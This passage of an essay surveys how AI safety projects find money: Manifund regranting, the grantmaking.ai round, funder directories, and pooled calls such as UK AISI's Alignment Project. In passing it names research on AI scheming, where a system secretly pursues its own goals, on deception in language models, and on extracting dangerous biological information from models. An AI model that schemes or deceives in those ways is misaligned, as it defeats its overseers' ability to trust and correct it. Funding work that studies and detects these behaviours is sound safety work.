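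SFF's own round is better evidence that an S-process can bring in money. SFF had planned for Tallinn alone to give $14 million to $28 million through the main round. When Moskovitz joined with $29 million, Tallinn still gave $34 million, so Moskovitz's money didn't replace what Tallinn had planned to give. The process could also handle the larger budget, since the software only had to go further down the evaluators' rankings. Before the results, Zvi wrote that he would happily see his choices funded with far more money than the round would have.

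That $29 million was new money for SFF, but it may not have increased total AI safety funding, since Moskovitz might otherwise have given it through Coefficient. Even if it didn't, having different evaluators could help good projects that Coefficient can't fund or has misjudged.

Lightcone Commons has since added another way to apply, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought. People who use it also enter the standard round automatically. A donor with a particular interest can use this arrangement to attract applicants the other funders might not have found. Whether it adds money depends on what Ought would have paid for without the platform.

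To measure what the platform adds, Habryka could ask each funder about their giving plans on their first call, as Nonlinear could have done with its donors. A year later, he could compare those plans with what each funder gave, through the platform and elsewhere.

The grants need a similar comparison. SFF publishes all its recommendations, and many of Coefficient's grants are public too, so anyone can count how many of the round's grantees neither had funded before. Some of those would be applicants imported from the Long-Term Future Fund, which might have funded them anyway, so they should be counted separately. Our researcher's grant would be a real gain if several funders who had never heard of the project split the $30,000 and no other funder would have paid it.

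## Public listings, regranting and funder directories

An earn-to-giver with $20,000 has too little money to take part in Lightcone Commons, but can read projects' funding requests on Manifund's website and give to any of them. Manifund also works with *regrantors*, people who receive a budget from a funder and use their own judgement to make grants from it. They assess projects, which most small donors don't have time to do.

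### From a posted project to a payment

To use Manifund, our researcher would post the $30,000 proposal on a public page, where regrantors and other visitors can comment. A regrantor who likes the project offers money, often with a short public explanation, and others can add to the offer. Manifund then approves the project and pays the researcher, who doesn't need to find a charity to receive the money. Regrantors can also seek out projects themselves. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought, wrote that he had asked it to apply.

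According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. In the latest budget cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 of them spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants. A little of this money went to projects outside AI safety, such as a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep.

| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of the money |
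|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or less | 72 | $0.18M | 9% |
| Over $5,000, up to $10,000 | 38 | $0.35M | 18% |
| Over $10,000, under $30,000 | 18 | $0.33M | 17% |
| $30,000 or more | 18 | $1.12M | 56% |

The median grant was about $6,500, so our researcher would be asking for an unusually large one. Only about four of the 18 largest grants appear, from their titles, to have paid for one person's research or career change, and Joel Becker made three of them. He made 11 grants in the cycle, averaging about $32,000. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, made 38, averaging less than $6,000. So our researcher's chances may depend on which regrantor reads the proposal.

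Several regrantors can also fund a project together. In December 2025, three of them gave $29,000 to a project on isolating knowledge about weapons of mass destruction inside language models. One gave $24,000 and the other two gave about $3,000 each. But about 60 of the nearly 90 projects in the cycle got money from only one regrantor, so most projects depended on one person's judgement.

Manifund's record gives the month of each grant but not the date of each proposal, so it can't be used to work out how long applicants waited. One case suggests that regrantors can act quickly. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, warned on its page that its funding would end in June 2025, and four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month. But Apart is well known and its appeal was urgent, so its case is weak evidence of how long applicants usually wait.

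The *Find funding fast* newsletter describes how Leo Gao, a friend of Manifund's founder Austin Chen, asked for help with the logistics of giving small grants and opened his programme the same day. By July 2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety. The newsletter quotes him asking for ideas "that others might be hesitant to fund". Gao might have given the money anyway, but Manifund saved him from setting up his own way to pay grantees.

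### Whom regrantors back

Manifund does not record whether regrantors already knew their grantees, but the regrantors' explanations of their grants give some clues. At least five of the eight projects that received the most money in the latest cycle had a backer who already knew the team or its work. Ethan Perez wrote that Forethought had influenced his own safety research. Gavin Leech could confirm that a filmmaker worked as cheaply as he claimed. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

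This isn't necessarily favouritism, because a regrantor who has followed a team for years can judge in an hour what would take a stranger days to check. Regrantors with other jobs can't spend days on a $5,000 grant. But applicants without connections can't count on a public page to make up for that. Newcomers may do better with small requests, such as money to present a poster at a conference, because the regrantor loses little if the grant is a mistake.

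Regrantors often believe they are funding projects that others have missed. Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers, writing that the existing funding system had missed it. Two of Lightcone's backers, including Mangla, thought it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. These are opinions about what would have happened without the money, and nobody seems to have checked whether projects that regrantors turned down found funding elsewhere.

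The listings alone brought in little money for these eight projects. Regrantors supplied $1.11 million of the $1.24 million the projects raised on Manifund. Of the remaining $124,000, Lightcone received $103,000 and Apart Research $20,000, while the other six projects raised nothing or almost nothing from anyone else. Some may not have needed more once a regrantor had covered their costs. Still, if many earn-to-givers were ready to fund good projects as soon as they found them, the listings should probably have attracted more of their money. Regranting seems to help mainly by giving money to more people who can assess projects.

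### A database with $1 million attached

The grantmaking.ai database is meant to cover the whole field, including organisations that have not asked for money. Its team creates profiles from public information. Each organisation or researcher can then take over their profile and add details such as how many months of funding they have left. Visitors can endorse and comment on projects. The team hopes that a donor with $500,000 will quickly find about 15 projects that still need funding and that several people she trusts consider excellent.

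To fill the database, the team opened a $1 million grant round on 29 June 2026. Its lead developer, Matt Brooks, set out the terms in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Grants would be $5,000 to $50,000, and individuals could apply. Anyone who applied by 13 July would get a priority review, and all decisions were due by 28 July. Anton Makiievskyi, the donor who had been anonymous before the launch, was funding the round. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* adds that grantees must post public updates every quarter and tell the team if they get other funding during the round.

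Three people reviewed the applications: Leech, Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has given away more than $1.5 million. All three are also Manifund regrantors, and together they made 54 of the 146 regrants in the latest cycle. Applicants with a proposal on Manifund could import it in one click. The round gave the reviewers a new budget, but if they had already passed over our researcher's project, it wouldn't get a fresh opinion.

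The team set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to regrant. This was an easy way to look for new grantmakers, because anyone could show good judgement in public without a job at a foundation. But it was risky, because the team would have to pick the winners long before anyone knew how the projects had turned out, and a commenter who wrote confidently could beat one who was usually right.

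Once the commenters' share is subtracted, the round could pay for 18 to 180 grants. The team appears not to have published how many people applied, how many got grants, how long decisions took, or how much anyone besides Makiievskyi gave. In September, Manifund listed at least 20 projects under the round, without amounts or decisions. They included freedom of information requests to European governments, support for an AI safety community in Argentina, and several studies of how language models work.

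Scott Alexander also advertised the round in *Open Thread 441* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, so it probably reached many people who don't follow AI safety funding closely. It isn't clear how many of them applied or gave money. Lightcone Commons later imported recent applications from the database, so at least one other group of funders has used them.

### "Not enough great applicants"

Ten days before the priority deadline, a potential applicant asked whether funders could make conditional pledges. This person was volunteering on AI safety projects while working full-time, and $5,000 would make no difference to them. They wanted to move into the field after gaining more experience, but only if funders promised enough money for them to leave their job.

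Brooks advised asking for the smallest amount that would make quitting possible. If that was $30,000 for six months, the applicant could set it as the minimum and would receive either all of it or nothing. The minimum also protects donors, because if three are each willing to give $10,000, none of them risks paying for a third of a project that never starts. But the volunteer wasn't ready to quit yet and wanted to know whether the money would be there later, which Brooks's advice didn't quite answer.

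A second reply came from Mckiev, probably Makiievskyi, who was answering questions about the round. He thought someone would be willing to pay the full cost of any good application. He wrote that there seemed to be an excess of funding and "not enough great applicants".

If he was right, a longer list of funders would do little for most current applicants. Donors would get more from helping people develop good projects, or from finding capable people who have never thought of asking for a grant. His comment is only an impression from before the deadline, when many people may not have finished their applications, but it is striking that a donor would admit to having trouble spending money well.

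Something similar happened to Marius Hobbhahn, a Manifund regrantor who had wanted to spend his budget on individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone instead, and explained that it wasn't the kind of grant he had planned to make. Our researcher, who works on detecting deception in language models, might have been the kind of person he was looking for. Hobbhahn may have seen several such proposals and disliked them all, or the right people may never have heard that he had money for them. A record of the proposals he read and turned down would help show which.

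Other funders have described the opposite problem. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that 654 people applied to the 2025 round of ACX Grants, Alexander's own grant programme, and 42 received funding. Alexander told the others that many had great ideas, but that sometimes he didn't have enough money and sometimes his team couldn't evaluate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it. But the programme also covers subjects other than AI safety, and the round took place a year before Mckiev's comment.

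In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applications at SFF in 2021, then finding plenty in 2024. By 2025, many good organisations were outgrowing what SFF could support. He was mostly looking at established organisations, while Mckiev was offering grants of up to $50,000, so both could be right. A field can have a few dozen organisations that could use another million dollars and still have few strong newcomers asking for $30,000.

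The money may not stay plentiful either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80% within two years. Much of the field's money depends on those companies, through their staff and the OpenAI Foundation, and he suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot invested in AI too. One commenter reported that Claude had put the chance of such a crash at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. If it happened, someone who had quit a job for a six-month grant might find the next grant much harder to get.

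### Applying in public

Before the launch, the grantmaking.ai team said that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public. By the time the round opened, it had changed this to "mostly public". Applicants could keep some sensitive details private, and reviewers could write private comments that donors could ask the team to share.

The original idea would let our researcher read successful proposals before writing one, and let a donor see other people's objections to a project. Manifund's list includes two projects to get more companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. A donor who sees both can ask how they differ, but a donor who receives only one by email might not realise that the other exists. Public explanations also let outsiders notice connections such as Mangla's.

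Some people have good reasons not to apply in public. A volunteer who wants to leave a full-time job would be revealing that on a page their employer could find. An applicant who needs money because of illness or a visa problem might prefer to explain that to one grantmaker. Letting applicants hide some details helps both. A project listed for months without funding may also look as if experts rejected it, unless its page shows whether a reviewer has assessed it.

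Some work is too sensitive to describe openly. A researcher who has found a way to get dangerous biological information from an AI model shouldn't publish the method to raise money for a fix. Political plans can be sensitive too. One project on the list was a playbook for AI safety advocates to use with the US government during an AI-related crisis, and their opponents can also read its description. Lightcone Commons, Zvi notes, accepts only participants who can be trusted to keep necessary confidences, so it suits such projects better. A public database could list them with a one-line summary and a contact person, but donors would then have to decide from a vague summary whether to get in touch.

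Open comments can also make reviewers less independent. One commenter on the announcement worried that reviewers would give too much weight to the first few comments or to famous names. The commenter suggested collecting everyone's first opinion privately, then recording how it changed after discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

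Reviewers who follow earlier comments could make a group less accurate, even when there are only three of them. Suppose each is right about 70% of projects. If they judge independently and the majority decides, they will be right about 78% of the time. If the second and third agree with whoever comments first, the group will be right only 70% of the time, and a donor who sees three endorsements will be more confident than she should be.

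Some of Manifund's regrants come in clusters that might reflect this kind of copying. In March 2026, four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which develops tools for overseeing AI systems. In February, five had backed Forethought, apparently starting with Nanda. The regrantors may have copied each other, agreed to share the cost, or reached the same conclusion separately. Collecting their opinions privately first would help distinguish these explanations, and little would be lost because everyone could still read the discussion afterwards.

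Private comments make it easier for reviewers to be frank, but they bring back part of the problem the database was meant to solve. A donor who browses the site will see the praise but may miss the warnings unless she knows to ask for them.

### Lists of funders and guides for donors

A directory is the simplest remedy for applicants who know only one or two funders. AISafety.com's funding page lists funders whether or not they are taking applications, and funders can add themselves. Its newsletter, which the site's volunteers planned to send about twice a month, covers new opportunities and those about to close. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also lists how much each funder gives and how to apply.

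A newsletter sent every two weeks can be too slow for a call for proposals with a short deadline. The priority deadline for the grantmaking.ai round was two weeks after the announcement. If the next newsletter came out at a random point in those two weeks, readers would have had an average of one week to apply. Someone who already had a proposal could apply in that time, but a newcomer might not be able to.

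Directories are also more useful if they show what funders have paid for. Manifund's *Trace* uses public sources to list AI safety grants, with separate pages for funders and recipients. Our researcher could use it to find funders who have paid for research on deception and write to them first. A grant from two years ago doesn't show whether the funder still has money or staff, so the researcher would also need to check the bulletin.

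Zvi's guide for donors covers organisations he assessed for SFF in 2024 and 2025, along with some that didn't apply. A companion website lets readers sort them by mission, funding needs and his confidence in them. He marks those he considers safe choices for modest donations, if the donor shares their goals. People who earn to give can therefore use some of an experienced evaluator's judgement for free.

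Zvi warns that he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application. He advises people making a donation that is large for them to do their own research, but tells small donors not to let that effort stop them from giving. He leaves out any organisation that asks. The guide also goes out of date as organisations raise money. Our researcher wouldn't appear in it because it covers only organisations.

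None of these directories or guides seems to have published evidence that it led to grants or donations that would not have happened otherwise. Subscriber numbers would not show whether anyone found a funder through a newsletter. Funders could learn more by asking applicants where they heard about the funder and whether they would have applied anyway. Zvi could ask the organisations in his guide to compare gifts from new donors in the month after publication with those in the month before, though many people give at the end of the year anyway, which would complicate the comparison.

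Even a well-connected writer can lack an up-to-date list of groups that need donations. In September 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* that billionaires had covered most of the obvious donation opportunities in AI safety. Some partisan organisations and political candidates still needed small donors because they couldn't take certain kinds of institutional money, but he didn't have a good list of them. A guide to these recipients could help earn-to-givers find places where $20,000 wouldn't simply replace money from a large foundation.

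A directory of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington might be short. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that there are only a handful and that most of them think alike about tactics. He expects newly rich AI employees either to give those few groups more than they can use well, which could provoke a political backlash, or to hold on to their money. A directory would help these donors find the existing groups, but somebody would still have to start any new ones.

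## Open calls backed by several funders

With a directory, our researcher still has to choose which funders to contact. In a *pooled call*, several funders back one application process and agree on one way of selecting projects, so applicants don't need to know any of the funders by name. This differs from a shared application, where each funder makes its own decision about which projects to support.

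If the ten funders in the earlier example pooled their hours, a single panel could spend five hours on each application, instead of each funder spending half an hour. But each applicant would then get one decision instead of ten, and a mistaken refusal would rule them out with all ten funders.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million). That announcement describes the £27 million as available, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes it as awarded.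 If it all went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

The first application form for the Alignment Project was short, allowing 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September and scheduled the first results for a week later. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 forms would take about 270 hours, or a week's work for seven people.

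UK AISI then gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final version, in case they favoured projects they had worked on. About 59% of shortlisted applicants received funding, so only around 40 wrote a full proposal that was not funded. UK AISI had warned that it would not give rejected applicants individual feedback.

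It planned to announce decisions by 19 November but did not do so publicly until 20 February 2026, though applicants may have heard sooner. The 60 projects came from just eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Our researcher's work on deception would have fitted the call, but their $30,000 budget was too small, because grants started at £50,000 (about $67,000). Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. But UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, so someone without savings would have needed an organisation willing to pay them before the grant money arrived.

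### Matching projects to backers

UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a formula for matching projects to backers, but its instructions to applicants show what mattered. Nonprofits and universities would typically get grants. Companies could get venture capital in exchange for a share of ownership. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general, so a two-year project probably needed another backer. Some money was only for applicants from one country. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute, announced that Canada's AI safety institute would give up to $1 million for Canadian research. Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

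Each backer could also score full applications by its own criteria, so the Alignment Project was partly a shared application. It isn't clear whether a backer could use its score to fund a project that the panel disliked, which would give applicants a second chance, or only to veto one that the panel liked.

Applicants could receive money from funders they could not have approached. OpenAI, Microsoft and AISTOF joined after applications closed, and AISTOF has no application form of its own. A group that refuses money from AI companies may not welcome this. It would have to check who was paying when the funding agreement arrived, and it would have only a week or two to sign.

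Joining a pooled call can save a new funder work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for projects that UK AISI had already vetted, enough for about 12 projects at the average of £450,000 each. OpenAI did not have to hire grantmakers, write a form or read 800 applications. It added no selection process and said it had no influence on the existing one.

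Some of those projects might have found money anyway. UK AISI let applicants have other funding if they declared it, so it could publish how many of the 60 had another backer. It could also ask the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down whether they went ahead with their projects, which would better show what the programme added.

### When the organiser stops

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, the project's website said applications were closed and UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". UK AISI gave no reason there but expected to run other academic grant programmes. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round lost the chance to apply to about 16 backers at once.

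The AI Safety Fund had a different problem with its organiser. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn set it up in late 2023 and together provided over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one set of calls drew over 100 proposals, and 11 grantees received more than $5 million. The grantees included Apollo Research, for work on monitoring AI agents for scheming, and several groups testing whether AI could help with biological or cyber attacks.

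The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, took over and said it would spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent research projects. This kept the fund going but put an industry body in charge of paying for independent tests of AI models. Applicants whose results might embarrass one of the four companies could reasonably prefer a different manager.

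A newer call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), brought in two funders that don't normally accept open applications. Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for projects on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The first form should take under an hour, and Astralis promised a final decision within eight weeks. Most grants were to range from $100,000 to $2 million, so this call would not suit our researcher either.

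### Another budget at the same funder

An applicant can also benefit from several budgets inside one institution. In 2026 Coefficient Giving ran a call for organisations that help people move into socially valuable careers, most of them outside AI safety, in fields such as global health and animal welfare. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports 474 applications, of which 111 reached a second stage. The careers team awarded 28 grants worth $13,075,301, and other Coefficient funds expected to support up to 16 more organisations.

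Suppose a group that trains researchers to improve vaccines had applied. The careers team might like the group but pass it on because it fitted the global health budget better. The group wouldn't need to know about that budget, write a second application or wait for another call. If all 16 transfers succeed, the transferred applicants will make up 36% of the organisations funded. But they still depend on a single institution, so a transfer protects them less against that institution's mistakes than a separate funder would.

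The careers team badly underestimated how many applications it would receive, giving only a 25% chance of more than 40. It had planned to spend about $5 million. Many of the strongest proposals came from organisations well outside effective altruism, including several the team had not known about. The team estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, though it describes such figures as early and uncertain.

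In this case, a large funder was unaware of many good applicants. Favaloro's team, by contrast, searched for technical AI safety projects and found few that were ready to start. One reason for the difference may be that Coefficient's careers call reached established organisations, including a World Bank fellowship and a vaccine-training programme at Johns Hopkins University. AI safety is a younger field and probably has fewer such organisations.

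Coefficient, then named Open Philanthropy, had earlier tried passing proposals to other donors. Its call for work on AI governance let applicants choose whether it could share their materials (Open Philanthropy, 2024). More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy, and most were interested in only a narrow part of its recommendations.

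These donors would therefore hear mainly about projects that Open Philanthropy's staff already liked. In October 2024 the staff had too many applications to review, so they raised the bar for inviting people to the next stage, knowing that they would reject some proposals they would previously have taken further. They probably wouldn't have recommended those proposals to the other donors. If applicants agreed, Open Philanthropy could have shown donors the applications it had no time to investigate, marked as unassessed.

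### A circle of donors

Meta Charity Funders is a group of donors who read the same applications and share what they know, but make their own grants. It supports projects that help other charities, for example by raising money for them, and most of its work is outside AI safety. In one round, about 60 projects applied and eight received a total of about $530,000 (Meta Charity Funders, 2025).

Two fundraising organisations, in Denmark and France, got 68% of the money. The other six grants ranged from $9,000 to $51,600, so a circle can handle requests as small as our researcher's. This circle also coordinated with Open Philanthropy, which was running a call for fundraising organisations at the same time, and the two co-funded some projects.

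The circle published its scoring criteria but did not count how often each one led to a refusal. It wanted a clear explanation of how the project would work, evidence that somebody needed it, results that members could measure or trace, and good value for money. It thought young organisations should prove they could carry out a simple plan before attempting a complicated one. Most of the projects it liked were either new ideas needing less than $50,000 or the work of organisations that already had good early results.

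The circle offers other donors its longer notes on projects it has funded. A donor could learn from these why members liked a grantee. Notes on refused projects would be more useful for spotting adverse selection, but members have the usual reasons to keep those private.

### Comparing success rates

| Call | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 800+ | 60 | 7.5% at most |
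| Coefficient's careers call | 474 | 28, plus up to 16 from other funds | 5.9%, or up to 9.3% |
| Meta Charity Funders | About 60 | 8 | About 13% |
| AI Safety Fund | 100+ | 11 | 11% at most |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

These rates are all far below the 50% or more that Nonlinear reported for SFF and the LTFF in 2023. The calls covered different subjects and reached different people, so the difference doesn't show that funders became stricter.

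Suppose 100 people apply to a call, 20 of them have good projects, and the funder can pay for 20. The success rate is 20%. The next year the funder advertises more widely and gets 400 applications, but still has money for only 20, so the rate falls to 5%.

If the 300 extra projects are all weak, the funder spends more time reading and makes the same 20 grants. If they are as good on average as the first 100, there are 80 good projects and 60 of them go unfunded. The funder can pick the best 20 of the 80, so its grants may be better than last year's. The success rate is 5% in both cases, but a bigger budget would fund more good projects only in the second.

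A lack of money was probably part of the problem for the Alignment Project, because OpenAI's late contribution paid for projects that had already passed review. Coefficient more than doubled its careers budget after seeing the applications, so its low acceptance rate more likely reflects wide reach and projects that didn't suit it. Meta Charity Funders had a higher acceptance rate, perhaps because it asked for a narrow kind of project and only about 60 applied.

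Astral Codex Ten said that ACX Grants refused good projects because of conflicts of interest, a poor match with its approach, or a lack of money or time. A second funder can help when there is a conflict of interest. One of ACX Grants' regular evaluators, a personal friend of Scott Alexander's, wanted $50,000 to make lamps that kill airborne germs, and an outside funder helped to cover the grant.

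Funders could make their success rates much more informative by publishing four numbers: how many applications were ineligible, how many they judged too weak, how many they liked but couldn't afford, and how many they never properly assessed. A researcher whose project was good but unaffordable should try another funder right away, while one with a weak project should probably change it first.

### Projects that nobody dislikes

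When funders have to agree, they may choose projects that everyone finds acceptable over ones that some of them love. Suppose five funders score two projects out of ten. The first gets 7 from everyone. The second gets 10, 10, 9, 2 and 2, for an average of 6.6. A joint panel that goes by the average will fund the first. If each funder decides alone and funds only projects it scores 9 or higher, three will want to fund the second and none will want to fund the first. Since assessors often disagree about good proposals, such cases may be common.

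The Alignment Project's rules could have a similar effect. Proposals had to pass all five of its criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether people could use the results) and the team's capacity to deliver. A brilliant idea that reviewers considered barely feasible would fail however well it did on the other four. If the chances of passing each criterion are independent, a cautious project with a 95% chance on each has a 77% chance of passing all five, while an unusual project with an 80% chance on each has a 33% chance.

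UK AISI's examples of funded projects suggest that it was open to unusual subjects. One applies the economics of incentives to AI systems and studies what designers could gain by making a system forget things. Another tests a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. But all three examples involve well-known academics, at universities such as Yale, MIT and Stanford, and reviewers may accept a strange idea more easily from a famous professor than from our researcher. UK AISI chose these three for an announcement, so the other 57 may be different.

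The third example is Scientist AI, a system from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its announcement did not explain how it handled this one. The best-known researchers in the field often advise funders and also need money from them, so recruiting reviewers with no connection to any applicant may be especially hard for a pooled call.

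A pool could protect unusual projects by setting aside 10% of its budget for ones that a single backer wants and the others doubt. In a £27 million pool, that would pay for six average projects. The S-process already allows something similar. The drawback is the unilateralist's curse, in which one overly optimistic funder can back a harmful project that the others would reject, so the others should be able to raise specific concerns about harm before the money goes out.

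UK AISI could check for this bias in joint selection by asking each backer to name, before seeing the panel's scores, the five projects it would most like to fund alone. If the panel rejected many of these projects because other reviewers disliked them, the backers could fund a few anyway and compare their results with those of the projects the panel chose.
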